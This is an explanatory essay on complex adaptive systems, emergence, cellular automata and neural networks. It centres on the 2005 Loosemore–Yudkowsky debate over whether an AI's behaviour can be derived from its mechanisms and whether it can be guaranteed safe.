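# Complex adaptive systems and intelligence: whether low-level mechanisms must relate to system-level behaviour

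## Complex adaptive systems and the question about parts and wholes

A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that change in response to one another and to their environment. Economies, ecosystems, immune systems, ant colonies and brains are the usual examples. The sociologist Walter Buckley coined the term in 1968, and since the 1980s it has also referred to a research field spanning biology, economics and computer science. The field's central problem is how low-level mechanisms relate to system-level behaviour. Low-level mechanisms are the rules by which individual parts work and interact, and system-level behaviour is what the whole does, described without reference to its parts.

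Writers on artificial intelligence now disagree about that connection. Some argue that if intelligence is a complex adaptive system, nobody can work out an AI's behaviour from its mechanisms or guarantee that it is safe. Others answer that mechanisms determine behaviour whether or not anyone understands them. Richard Loosemore, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argued about this on a mailing list in 2005. Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for mechanisms to "relate" to behaviour, and the word can mean at least four things.

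### Two founders, two definitions

The computer scientist John Holland gave the best-known account of complex adaptive systems. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) defined them as systems with large numbers of components, "often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn". In his account, these systems share four features. Many agents send and receive signals at the same time. Each agent responds to particular signals with particular actions, which may include sending another signal. Groups of rules combine into reusable routines, which an agent can recombine to deal with new situations. Agents also change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance.

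The last feature is the hard one to build. A chess player learns who won only at the end of the game, and gets little information about which early moves prepared the win. An adapting agent has the same problem, and Holland's model of an agent, the classifier system, includes a way to deal with it. Signals are strings of 1s and 0s. A rule has a condition such as 1####, where # accepts either digit, so the signal 10011 satisfies it. Satisfied rules use their own "strength" to bid for the right to post signals, and the winners transfer their bids to the rules whose signals triggered them. A rule that helps to bring about a reward, even through many intermediate rules, therefore tends to grow stronger. A procedure modelled on breeding then combines strong rules into new ones, which replace weak rules.

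Holland wrote that an agent's rules completely determine its repertoire. In the same article, he warned that the traditional method of studying the parts and adding up their behaviours "does not work", because the interactions also need study. The two statements are compatible, though people sometimes defend one as though it refuted the other.

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann used the term differently. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, he described a complex adaptive system as one that receives a flow of information about itself and its surroundings and condenses the regularities it finds into a short message, or "schema". He said Holland would call this an adaptive agent. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Murray on CAS*, Gell-Mann adds that the system acts on a schema, that several schemata compete, and that the results of acting in the world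 affect which of them wins. A single trader is therefore a complex adaptive system in Gell-Mann's sense, but in Holland's sense the trader is an agent within one, the market. A brain fits both descriptions, but some AI systems may not, since a machine might compress experience into a revisable model without having parts that adapt to one another in Holland's sense.

Gell-Mann also helped found the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico in 1984, with George Cowan, David Pines and others, most of them scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They wanted a forum outside university departments, and they gave it a small resident faculty, many visitors and no tenured posts. Gell-Mann told the Academy of Achievement that its purpose was to let people from virtually all fields study together how complex adaptive systems work. The entry *complex adaptive system* in the institute's Complexity Explorer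 glossary adds that new structure with new properties may emerge in such systems. None of these definitions includes the claim that behaviour cannot be derived from mechanisms, which needs a separate argument.

### A colony without a manager

Harvester ants in the deserts of the southwestern United States forage for seeds scattered by wind and floods. Foragers lose water in the dry air, and the colony gets water from the fats in the seeds, so its water balance depends on how many ants are outside. No ant sets that number. In *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018) describe how it arises from contacts between ants. A forager waiting near the nest entrance touches antennae with foragers bringing in food, and is likely to leave after enough contacts in a short time. When seeds are plentiful, ants find them and return sooner,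 contacts become more frequent, and more ants go out. Colonies live for 20 to 30 years and differ in how they regulate foraging. These differences persist from year to year even though the workers are short-lived.

Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, turned the contact rule into an equation. Divide time into short slots. Let Aₙ be the number of foragers that return with food in slot n, Dₙ the number that leave, and αₙ the rate at which ants leave. Then

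αₙ = max(αₙ₋₁ − q·Dₙ₋₁ + c·Aₙ − d, α_min)

Each returning ant raises the rate by c, and each departing ant lowers it by q because fewer ants are then waiting at the entrance. The rate also falls by d in every slot, but it never drops below a small floor. The number of ants that leave is a random draw with mean αₙ.

To test this, the team ran 62 field trials in which they kept foragers from returning for about three minutes, which reduced the rate of departures, and compared the real departures with simulated ones. The two matched only roughly, with an average relative error of about 0.6. The team also chose c afresh for each trial, so the model was fitted to the data and did not forecast them. The simulated departures followed the returns more closely than the real ones did, which suggests that something besides contacts affects when foragers leave. Pagliara and colleagues propose that one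 factor is a change in how strongly foragers respond to contacts after they have been out in the heat and dry air.

### The Game of Life

Ants are messy, and the people who argue about parts and wholes often prefer a system whose rules they know exactly. The favourite is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which reached the public through Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*. It is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update together by one local rule. In Life the grid is infinite, every cell is either alive or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step:

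- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive;
- any other live cell dies;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

Conway settled on these rules after long experiment, with the aim of making populations hard to predict. The pattern that later writers cite most is the glider, five live cells that pass through the following stages (# is a live cell):

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
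. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell further down and to the right. On an otherwise empty board, this repeats forever. No cell has moved, since cells only switch on and off.

Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, behaves very differently. When Gardner wrote, Conway had followed it for 460 steps and did not know how it would end. It keeps producing scattered fragments until step 1,103. After that, all that remains is six gliders moving away and small patterns that stay still or blink.

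### Weak and strong emergence

People usually call what the glider does "emergence", but they use the word for two quite different ideas. *Varieties of Emergence*, a workshop note by the philosopher David Chalmers (2002), calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower level, and strongly emergent when those truths are not deducible from the lower level even in principle. Gliders are weakly emergent because few people would guess them from the rules, even though they follow from the rules and the starting pattern.

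Surprise depends on the observer, and another philosopher, Mark Bedau, wanted a definition that did not. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he calls a property weakly emergent if someone with complete knowledge of the parts could derive it, but only by simulating the system step by step. Even an imaginary, enormously fast calculator would have to go through the steps. By this test the R pentomino is a better example than the glider, whose whole future is clear after four steps. Bedau's definition is also more relevant to AI, where the worry is about behaviour that the parts determine but that is hard or impossible to work out without running the system.

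Strong emergence is more radical, though Chalmers's version is less so than the name suggests. He sees one clear case, conscious experience, and even there he holds that an exact duplicate of a brain would have the same experiences, by a law of nature that physics does not contain. The philosopher C. D. Broad, who gave the older theory of emergence its fullest form in 1925, held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Broad thought that nobody could deduce emergent features from the parts, but that the lower level "completely determined" them. For a system to behave in ways its parts do not determine, the low-level laws would have to be incomplete, so that certain large arrangements have effects which those laws do not yield. Chalmers finds this coherent but knows of no compelling example. He considers quantum measurement the likeliest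 place to find one.

This last version is the one that matters in a dispute about what machines do, and hardly anyone defends it. Chalmers wrote in a 1990 newsgroup post, *Thoughts on emergence*, that very few sophisticated people since the nineteenth century had believed in inexplicable emergence. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science. The case against it is more direct for software. If strong emergence occurred in the Game of Life, a dead cell with three live neighbours would sometimes stay dead because of the larger pattern around it. Anyone could check for that, and a programmer who found such a cell would look for a bug. Sceptics about derivation don't need strong emergence anyway. Loosemore's argument, for example, can be made with weak emergence alone.

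### Neural networks in brief

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large calculations made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. Calculating an output from an input this way, layer after layer, is called a forward pass. For example, three neurons can compute whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1 when each is either 0 or 1. The first neuron computes x + y. The second computes x + y − 1, replacing a negative result with zero. The third subtracts twice the second result from the first, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Neither of the first two neurons computes this function by itself. A person can pick these weights by hand, but a large network gets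 its weights from training. Training starts with random weights, runs forward passes on examples and measures the error. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process a vast number of times. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of weights set this way. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and each forward pass yields probabilities for the next piece of text, from which the program usually draws at random.

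Chalmers gave such networks and the Game of Life as core examples of emergence. Simple units in a network combine in simple ways to produce interesting behaviour, whereas the complexity of a conventional program's behaviour comes from complexity that a programmer put there.

### Four meanings of "relate"

Mechanisms *determine* behaviour if the same mechanisms, starting state and inputs always give the same behaviour, with random draws counted among the inputs. The Game of Life meets this condition, so the R pentomino settles at step 1,103 every time it is run. The ant equation meets it too. Two runs usually differ, but they match if the second reuses the random draws from the first. Clear exceptions are hard to find. Quantum measurement may be one, since on some interpretations the ordinary equation for the motion of particles does not fix what happens during a measurement, and a separate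 law applies instead. Most apparent exceptions come from leaving out an input. For example, a colony with the same stream of returning ants may send out fewer foragers on a dry day, so humidity has to be included as an input.

To *derive* a system's behaviour is to work it out from the mechanisms by a method shorter than running the system. Bedau describes a cellular automaton called Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive and no cell ever dies. A single live cell grows into a square that gains one row on every side at each step, so after t steps it has (2t + 1)² live cells. We can therefore calculate that there will be 4,004,001 after a thousand steps without running the system. For the R pentomino in the Game of Life, Bedau holds that the only way to find out what it would do was to run it. The two rules are about equally simple, so the simplicity of the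 parts does not determine whether behaviour can be derived. The choice of system does not determine it either, because we can derive that a glider alone on a Life board will be 250 cells further along its diagonal after a thousand steps. The same system can have some behaviours with shortcuts and others that, as far as anyone knows, have none, so calling it "complex" does not tell us whether a particular behaviour can be derived.

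To *explain* behaviour is to give an account of how the mechanisms produce it that a person can follow and use. The ant equation does this reasonably well. Someone who understands it can say why blocking the returning foragers cuts departures, and what a shortage of seeds would do. A person can explain a system's behaviour without being able to derive it. For example, someone can build a computer inside the Game of Life, with streams of gliders as signals and other patterns as logic gates. The designer could account for every gate but would still have to run the machine to get the answer to a long calculation. Large neural networks are the standard example of opaque mechanisms, where explanation fails. Anyone who has the weights can inspect each one and repeat every multiplication, but nobody can yet say how the weights produce most of what a large language model does. How far research has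 reduced this opacity is an empirical question, and the answer keeps changing.

A mechanism *resembles* behaviour if it shows the same kind of order. In Spreading Life it does, since each cell passes life to its neighbours and the whole pattern spreads. In the glider it doesn't, because the pattern travels but the rule contains nothing about travel. Researchers changed their minds about the mechanism behind ant foraging. Colonies forage less as they fill up, and an earlier analysis suggested that each forager decides whether to go out again by sensing her own food load and how fast it is changing. Each ant would then contain a small counterpart of the colony's regulation. Baltiansky, Frankel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent regulation of ant foraging frequency through a computationally inexpensive forager movement rule*, re-examined the foragers' paths through the nest and found that a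 simple movement rule might be enough instead. The colony's behaviour is the same on either account. In AI, the corresponding question is whether a system that reasons well by the laws of probability must be made of parts that do so too.

Two people who have just watched the R pentomino settle could seem to disagree about whether the rule must relate to the outcome, yet both be right. One says it must, because the same start always leads to the same end. The other says it need not, because nobody could have worked out from the rule that settling would take 1,103 generations without playing the game, and because nothing in the rule looks like the debris on the board. The first person is talking about whether the rule determines the outcome, and the second about whether the outcome can be derived from the rule or resembles it. The same misunderstanding can arise about an AI, with more serious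 consequences.

The word "must" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a connection cannot fail to hold, as when the low-level steps of a correctly working program determine its behaviour. It can also express a demand that engineers build only systems whose behaviour they can derive, or at least explain. An example from a cellular automaton cannot refute this demand, but a good argument that no system meeting it could be intelligent would undermine it. The two camps disagree about whether such a system could be intelligent.

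## The case that behaviour cannot be derived from mechanisms

Richard Loosemore, who worked on AI and cognitive science, argued in 2005 that most AI researchers were designing their systems in a way that could not succeed. He made this argument on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a "Friendly AI", one that its designers could be sure in advance would treat people well. Yudkowsky had renounced what he called "blind exploration" and resolved to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. Loosemore doubted that anyone could do this with a system that really was intelligent. He argued that a designer could not derive an AI's behaviour from its mechanisms by analysis, though he did not deny that the mechanisms determine the behaviour.

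### What adaptive systems tend to do

In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) starts from observations of systems that people have built from many similar parts, each simple but able to do some computation. The parts exchange messages, respond to outside influences and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically. Some "latch up", settling into a fixed state soon after being switched on and staying there. A minority show orderly behaviour, and Loosemore calls only these Complex, with a capital C.

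Complex systems in this sense often have regularities that "do not appear to be derivable" from the local rules by analytic mathematics, that is, with formulas like the one for the number of live cells in Spreading Life. The same regularities occur in systems with very different local rules. Loosemore later called the gap between local rules and global regularities the global-local disconnect.

This is a reasonable report of what simulated systems tend to do, but Loosemore gives no counts and no list of systems, so a reader cannot tell how common each outcome is. The categories are also rough, because a system of adaptive parts that reliably settled on right answers would count as latched up, though nobody would call it a failure. A pocket calculator also goes to a fixed state and stays there when it displays an answer.

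Loosemore argues that some of these derivations are impossible, not just that nobody has managed them so far. He points out that mathematicians can solve only a tiny fraction of the equations that can be written down, and adds that many thinkers since Kurt Gödel believe some of the rest are impossible to solve. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Loosemore's example is the Game of Life. Deriving its regularities would require a function that takes in the rule and returns a description of every regular form, including the glider guns, which are patterns that keep emitting gliders. Loosemore says that this function "does not exist" and will never be found.

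His wording has become much stronger, moving from "do not appear to be derivable", which is a report of experience, to "does not exist", a mathematical claim for which he offers no proof. His test is also very demanding. A method that yields every regular form in Life may well be unattainable, but a designer usually needs to know one property of one system, and some of those are easy to derive, such as where a lone glider will be after a thousand steps. The cells in Life also never adapt. Loosemore uses Life as an easy case, assuming that adaptive parts would be harder still to analyse. That may be so, but adaptation can also make a system easier to predict. In Holland's classifier system, for example, the bidding pushes agents towards whatever earns a reward, from many different starting rules.

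Loosemore's argument would work just as well if behaviour could be derived from mechanisms in principle but not in practice. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined unpredictable emergence in much the same way as weak emergence, in a passage that Michael Wilson (2005) quoted in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*. On this definition, prediction from the parts is possible in principle but takes an extreme amount of computation. A designer who cannot carry out that computation is in much the same position as one for whom no calculation exists. Loosemore said in 2008 that his case rested on experience with tangled, nonlinear mechanisms and not on mathematical incomputability.

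### Why an AI would be such a system

Loosemore's targets were designers who thought of intelligence as reasoning by the laws of probability. They are called Bayesians after Bayes's theorem, which tells a reasoner how far to revise a belief in a hypothesis H when evidence E comes in. One form of it is

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

A Bayesian designer might build a machine from many units, each of which keeps the odds of one statement and updates them by Bayes' rule as messages arrive. Loosemore accepts that such a core might be as predictable as any ordinary program, but he objects that the programmer has usually supplied the concepts. A unit stands for chairs, for example, because someone labelled it that way. A general intelligence would have to form its own concepts from what it sees and does, including abstract ones far from anything in its original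 program, and connect them to things in the world. Researchers call this last task the grounding problem.

Loosemore expects the complexity to come in here, since these parts adapt most to one another and to the environment. He predicts that a Bayesian system will run well for a while on knowledge its programmers arranged for it, and then gradually stop working. He compares this to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, where the first few fit and the error only shows over a larger area.

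A small case of this sort is easy to construct. Suppose units A and B both keep the odds that it is raining, and both start at 1 to 1. A detects a wet street, which is three times as likely if it is raining as if it is not, and moves to 3 to 1. It reports this to B, which also moves to 3 to 1 and reports back. If A treats the report as new evidence, it moves to 9 to 1. When A passes that on, B moves to 27 to 1. Both units have followed the formula at every step, yet they are nearly certain of rain when their only evidence is one wet street.

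Engineers know how to prevent this. If the connections contain no loops, and each unit omits from its messages whatever it learned from the recipient, the network as a whole gets the odds exactly right. So a system whose parts reason by Bayes's theorem can also reason that way as a whole. Loosemore could reply that such a network has fixed concepts, and that nobody can lay out connections in advance for concepts the system has yet to invent.

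Loosemore put the general argument as a dilemma the next day in a follow-up, *Re: The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005). An imaginary complexity theorist tells the Bayesians that whenever people put such adaptive mechanisms into a system, it becomes chaotic, dead or complex. Chaotic and dead systems are useless. But if a Bayesian AI were complex and also worked as planned, its parts and its overall behaviour would be of the same kind, and the theorist has never seen a complex system like that. It would be "an utter freak", and Loosemore invokes Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, against believing in freaks. He challenges anyone who thinks a machine can learn rich new concepts without complex mechanisms to build one and show it working.

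The argument generalises from other systems, so its strength depends on how those systems were chosen. Loosemore refers to a "massive body of evidence" and to work at the Santa Fe Institute, but cites no particular study. His definition also skews the sample. He reserves the word "Complex" for systems whose regularities seem underivable, which probably excludes any system whose behaviour can be derived from its parts. In addition, complexity researchers mostly build systems to see what they will do, whereas an engineer looks for the unusual design that does what is wanted, which may exist even if most designs fail.

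The other premise, that a machine can't learn its own concepts without mechanisms of this kind, is an assumption. Nobody could test it in 2005, because nobody had built a general intelligence by any method. Loosemore can fairly demand a working example from someone who says that a Bayesian design will obviously work, but that demand gives no reason to think the design will fail.

### Epicycles and ellipses

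Loosemore also argued that the Bayesians had mistaken a formalism that roughly describes a system for the mechanism inside it. He compared them to the followers of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and accounted for the planets' irregular movements with epicycles, which are circles whose centres travel along larger circles. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can reproduce almost any repeating path, so a good fit is very weak evidence of what moves the planets.

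Yudkowsky bet Loosemore that he could describe how AIXI would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence Loosemore named, "given infinite computing power". AIXI is an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, revises the weights by Bayes's theorem and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Loosemore answered that the Ptolemaic astronomers could have made the same offer if allowed an infinite number of epicycles.

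Yudkowsky replied that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, and that Loosemore had the comparison the wrong way round. If planets move in ellipses but ellipses take too much computation, astronomers have to approximate them with epicycles. They should still know that the true path is an ellipse, because that knowledge will help them find good approximations. In Yudkowsky's version, exact probability theory is the ellipse, and the epicycles are the less demanding methods that a real machine can run. He had already said that he used Bayesian theory to measure the power of an intelligence. Knowing how to measure lift helps a great deal in building an aeroplane, even though it does not provide a design.

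Loosemore answered that he had never meant that some task would defeat a Bayesian machine with infinite computing power. Copernicus could not point to an observation that Ptolemy's system failed to fit either. Because Copernicus still assumed circular motion, he also needed epicycles, and his finished model had at least as many circles as the old ones. He offered greater simplicity and elegance instead, and Loosemore said that his own argument made the same kind of appeal.

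Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge as Loosemore first made it. A standard for judging how well a system reasons is not a hypothesis about its parts, so it still applies if the parts work differently. But the reply does not solve the builder's problem. If the exact method takes too much computation, somebody has to choose mechanisms that take less and then show that together they come close to the ideal. This requires a link between local rules and the behaviour of the whole, and Loosemore doubted that anyone could derive that link for a system that learns. Yudkowsky had set himself a standard that seems to require such a derivation.

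The comparison with Copernicus is somewhat generous to Loosemore, because Copernicus had a rival to Ptolemy's model. In these posts Loosemore gave a reason to distrust the existing approach, but refused to discuss alternatives until his readers had understood that reason.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Loosemore set out an alternative in "Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology", a paper for a May 2006 workshop in Washington, DC, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The proceedings were published in 2007. His claims in this paper are more measured. He writes that the disconnect makes it "virtually impossible" to derive global behaviour from local rules, and that it is "arguable" that intelligent systems must involve some complexity. If so, AI researchers should not expect an analytic relation between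 a system's mechanisms and its performance. He recommends that they experiment systematically to find out how different local mechanisms affect the whole system, an approach he calls theoretical psychology. He adds that the few earlier attempts at something similar quickly produced impressive results.

In a mailing-list message of October 2007, Loosemore said the paper's central question was whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted in Life and then found a rule that would produce them. Readers had concentrated instead on whether anyone can predict the patterns from the rule.

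Loosemore contrasts this with Newton, who knew that the planets move in ellipses and was looking for the cause. Newton arrived at a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and proved that it produces elliptical orbits. In Loosemore's view, Newton could find the law only because a compact relation connects it to the orbits. If the orbits had come from interactions among five million species of particle, and simulation had been the only way to discover their shape, Newton would have had no basis for guessing the law. One of Loosemore's critics had said that running many simulations and looking for patterns is a form of prediction. Loosemore thought that this stretched the meaning of the word, and that such predictions would be useless anyway to someone who starts with the desired behaviour and needs to find the rules.

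This is the strongest part of his case, because designers always have to work in that direction. Without a derivation to run backwards, a designer can propose rules and test them. Whether that is practical depends on how many possible rules there are. A rule of the same type as Life's determines what happens to a live cell and to a dead cell for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such rules, and a computer could try them all. If the rule may instead depend on exactly which of the nine cells are alive, it must set an outcome for each of 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, which allows 2⁵¹² possible rules. That is a 155-digit number of rules, too many to try one by one with any amount of computing.

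Researchers who cannot derive a mechanism have options other than blind search, though. Conway himself started with a loosely described behaviour, unpredictability, and found a rule by experiment. More importantly, neural network training uses the error on examples to find usable weights among far more possibilities than anyone could try, without deriving them from the desired behaviour. The method was well known when Loosemore wrote. Its success supports his view that AI researchers can make progress by experiment, but it counts against the idea that they would have almost nothing to guide them without a compact relation.

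The Newton example also exposes a weakness in the argument about freaks. An ellipse looks nothing like an inverse-square law, yet it follows from one, so behaviour can be derived from a mechanism it does not resemble. Loosemore tends to conflate resemblance with derivability. A Bayesian designer could accept that no intelligent system has Bayesian parts and still hope to prove that some other kind of part yields good reasoning.

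In October 2005, Loosemore had described a practical version of his programme on SL4. He wanted software that would let someone who was not an expert programmer create 100 designs for a cognitive system, each with different local mechanisms. The user would feed them all the same data, compare their behaviour and finish within a week, then start on the next 100. Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, objected that this approach was not new. People had been experimenting with mixtures of local mechanisms for at least two decades, he wrote, citing Holland's classifier systems among other examples. Loosemore asked for one case in which someone had systematically varied the mechanisms of a complete AGI. Wilson replied that nobody had a complete AGI to vary. His closest example was Eurisko, a self-modifying program whose author, Douglas Lenat, had tried hundreds of hand-written rules of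 thumb for it.

Wilson also doubted that people could invent designs at that rate. A hundred designs a week would have to be either very simple, which would make the search too coarse to find much, or very similar, which would make it too slow to get far. Loosemore's own argument strengthens this objection, because if small changes in the mechanisms can have effects that nobody can foresee, the results for 100 designs may be little help in predicting the 101st.

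### The concept-builder units

Many readers found the argument hard to picture, and Loosemore later made up an example to show what the problem might look like from the inside. In it, evolution, while improving simple nervous systems, comes upon "concept-builder" units, whose collective activity he calls "organized mayhem". Each unit struggles permanently with the others, though most are asleep at any moment. Some have offspring, and some become obsessed with what a small cluster of other units is doing.

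Someone who looked inside would still notice a good deal of order. One unit would seem to stand for chairs, another for being upside down, another for desperation. When units had offspring, two concepts would seem to have combined to form a third. But in Loosemore's story the system works because of the mayhem, and its intelligence collapses if some of the mayhem is removed. An engineer might well miss this, assume the mayhem was just waste left behind by evolution, and build a tidy version in which every unit has a precise meaning and new concepts form in a controlled way.

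He does not suppose that a mind would have to be mayhem throughout. It might be 99% understandable, with 1% that seems to serve no purpose and that the rest cannot work without. And there would be no relation at all between what the missing mechanisms do for the system and what they look like, so an engineer who knew exactly what was lacking would still have no idea what to add. This leaves a builder with three options:

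1. Build the tidy version and hope. In the imagined situation, it never works.
2. Build the tidy version and then look for the missing mechanisms. This could conceivably work, but the builder would have to go through a catalogue of all possible mechanisms. Even a tiny fraction of the effort that evolution spent would take forever, and there may be nothing in the catalogue that can rescue that particular design.
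3. Stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system, since evolution has already done the searching, and make up the remaining difference by adjusting parameters.

Loosemore thought that most AI researchers had chosen the first option and that a few of the more enlightened ones, such as Goertzel, had chosen the second. He recommended the third.

Loosemore offers the example as an illustration, so it is not evidence that minds are like this. A part that looks pointless could plausibly be indispensable, but the story also requires that a mechanism's appearance give no clue at all to its function, which is much harder to accept. Someone with a working system could disable the odd mechanism and learn something about what it contributes from what went wrong. Loosemore's engineer cannot do this because he has only the tidy version. Researchers can do it to brains, within limits, and to any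 part of a trained neural network, so whether such networks contain indispensable, meaningless parts is a question for experiment.

The third option is also less safe than it looks, because copying the human system closely enough requires knowing which of its features matter. By hypothesis, the vital 1% looks like noise, so it is the part a careful engineer would be most likely to leave out.

### Guarantees and risks

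In his first post, Loosemore concluded about safety that if AI systems that work are complex, "then guarantees are impossible", and it is a waste of time to look for them. He was talking about absolute guarantees and the way Yudkowsky was trying to get them. He explicitly left room for other indications that an AI is friendly, and he said he believed AGI could be built. On this last point he differs from Landgrebe and Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is impossible because no one can model a complex system like the brain mathematically in a form that a computer could run.

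Complexity alone does not rule out guarantees, because it is sometimes possible to prove something about a system's behaviour without being able to derive the behaviour in general. The motion of a pendulum that swings widely through the air has no simple formula. Yet anyone can prove that, if nobody pushes it, it will never swing higher than the point from which it was released, because air resistance only takes energy away. Loosemore's conclusion therefore follows only if friendliness is one of the properties that can't be derived. It may be, because friendliness would have to cover everything an AI might do in any situation, and it is much harder to define than the height of a swing. But showing this would require a separate argument about friendliness. Wilson's response was that builders should keep to designs that allow proofs, which would resemble ordinary software more than living things.

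Loosemore did not think the lack of proof mattered much. "Proofs are for mathematicians", he wrote in October 2005. He compared demanding proof about an AGI's behaviour to demanding proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf, which nobody can provide. He planned to give an AI a system of motives and emotions separate from its immediate goals, and to test small versions in simple virtual worlds. Researchers would watch whether these versions cooperated and how they reacted to threats, and might follow their thoughts for signs of breakdown. Wilson found some of this reasonable as research but "ridiculously unsafe" as a route to a friendly AI, since trial and error on that problem would "probably get everyone killed". He also doubted that the results would generalise. Loosemore's own tiles example supports that doubt, because if a system's reasoning can work on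 a small scale and go wrong as it grows, its good behaviour presumably can too.

Loosemore (2006) reissued the posts the next year in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, adding a postscript that is more cautious than the text above it. He claimed only that there were "overwhelming indications" that a full Bayesian AGI would be complex, not that it must be, and said it would be "extraordinarily interesting" if it turned out otherwise. In the message about concept-builders, he went further and described the whole argument as one about risks. He asked how likely intelligent systems are to be complex, and what the consequences of ignoring the problem would be if it were real. He concluded that the risks were so high that researchers should assume the worst.

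An argument from risk needs less support than an argument from certainty, but it still needs some idea of the odds, and Loosemore says in the same message that nobody will ever be able to establish them. He also doesn't compare the harm of ignoring the problem with the harm of wrongly giving up on design, which would be serious for anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that an AI built by trial and error could be disastrous. His closest thing to evidence about the odds is the history of AI. He says that fifty years of promising starts that never grew into general intelligence are just what one should expect if he is right, but one would also expect them if computers had been too slow or the problem was simply hard. That run of failures has since ended with systems whose weights came from training, not from a theory of intelligence. Their success is consistent with Loosemore's prediction that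 hand-designed reasoning systems would stall, but it weakens his case for copying the human mind, since these networks follow the brain's design only loosely.

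## The case that opaque mechanisms still determine behaviour

Even if nobody will ever derive an AI's behaviour from its parts, the two can still be related. A program does what its instructions and data make it do, whether or not anyone understands them. This is correct, and almost nobody in the dispute denies it, but it is less clear how much of the dispute it settles.

### From mechanisms to output

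The argument has four steps:

1. What a program outputs is a function of its code, its weights (if it has any), its current state and its input, with random draws counted as input.
2. A function gives only one result for the same arguments. Two runs therefore cannot differ in output unless they differ in code, weights, state or input.
3. So the mechanisms are related to the behaviour, even if nobody can trace how.
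4. To call the mechanisms opaque is to describe the people inspecting them. The machine works the same way whether or not they understand it.

Philosophers call the relation in step 2 supervenience. The three-neuron network described earlier, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is a small example. Its last neuron subtracts twice the second neuron's result from the first's, so the inputs 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0. If it subtracted the second neuron's result only once, the same inputs would give 2 − 1 = 1, and the network would output 1 if at least one input is 1.

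Apparent exceptions to step 1 usually have an ordinary explanation. For example, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. One common reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order can vary with how many other requests the machine is handling, so a full description of the machine's state has to include the order.

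When a system acts in the world, its input also includes responses to its actions. If an AI agent sends emails, the replies depend partly on what it wrote and partly on the people who answer. The agent's mechanisms determine what it does next only in combination with those replies, so someone who knew every weight but nothing about the correspondents still couldn't predict how the exchange would go.

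Of the four senses of "relate", the argument establishes only that mechanisms *determine* behaviour. It leaves open whether anyone can *derive* the behaviour, as the R pentomino illustrates, or *explain* it. A record of every multiplication in a forward pass would fully account for the output, but no person could follow it, and the four steps don't guarantee that a shorter account exists. They also don't imply that the mechanisms *resemble* the behaviour.

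Different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose someone doubles the second neuron's weights and constant, then has the last neuron subtract the second neuron's result once instead of twice. The network gives the same outputs as before, even though its weights are different. Step 2 therefore doesn't help a designer who starts from the behaviour and needs to find the mechanisms, and it doesn't answer Loosemore's question about whether Conway could have worked backwards from the patterns he wanted.

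Step 4 needs the most care. Opacity is not a component of the machine, so Yudkowsky is right, up to a point, that ignorance is in the map and not in the territory. But an observer's ignorance can be caused partly by the system itself. Yudkowsky's slogan fits explaining a system's behaviour better than deriving it. Even Bedau's imaginary calculator, which knows everything about the parts, has to go through the steps to derive what the system does. If a system really has no shortcut, that is a property of the system, and a better observer would still have to go through the steps.

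### What the complexity side concedes

Goertzel was more sympathetic to complexity theory than Yudkowsky was, but his definition of unpredictable emergence assumes that the parts determine the system's behaviour. Under that definition, the behaviour is unpredictable only because predicting it would take too much computation. If the parts did not determine the behaviour, even a computer with unlimited power could not predict it from them.

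Goertzel also distinguished emergence from chance. He wrote that emergent behaviour can appear, or fail to appear, in algorithms with or without random draws. The R pentomino is hard to predict even though it involves no chance, and a million coin tosses will come up heads about half the time even though each toss is random. Wilson, who was arguing on Yudkowsky's side, agreed with him about chance but added that in practice random methods seemed more likely to show emergence.

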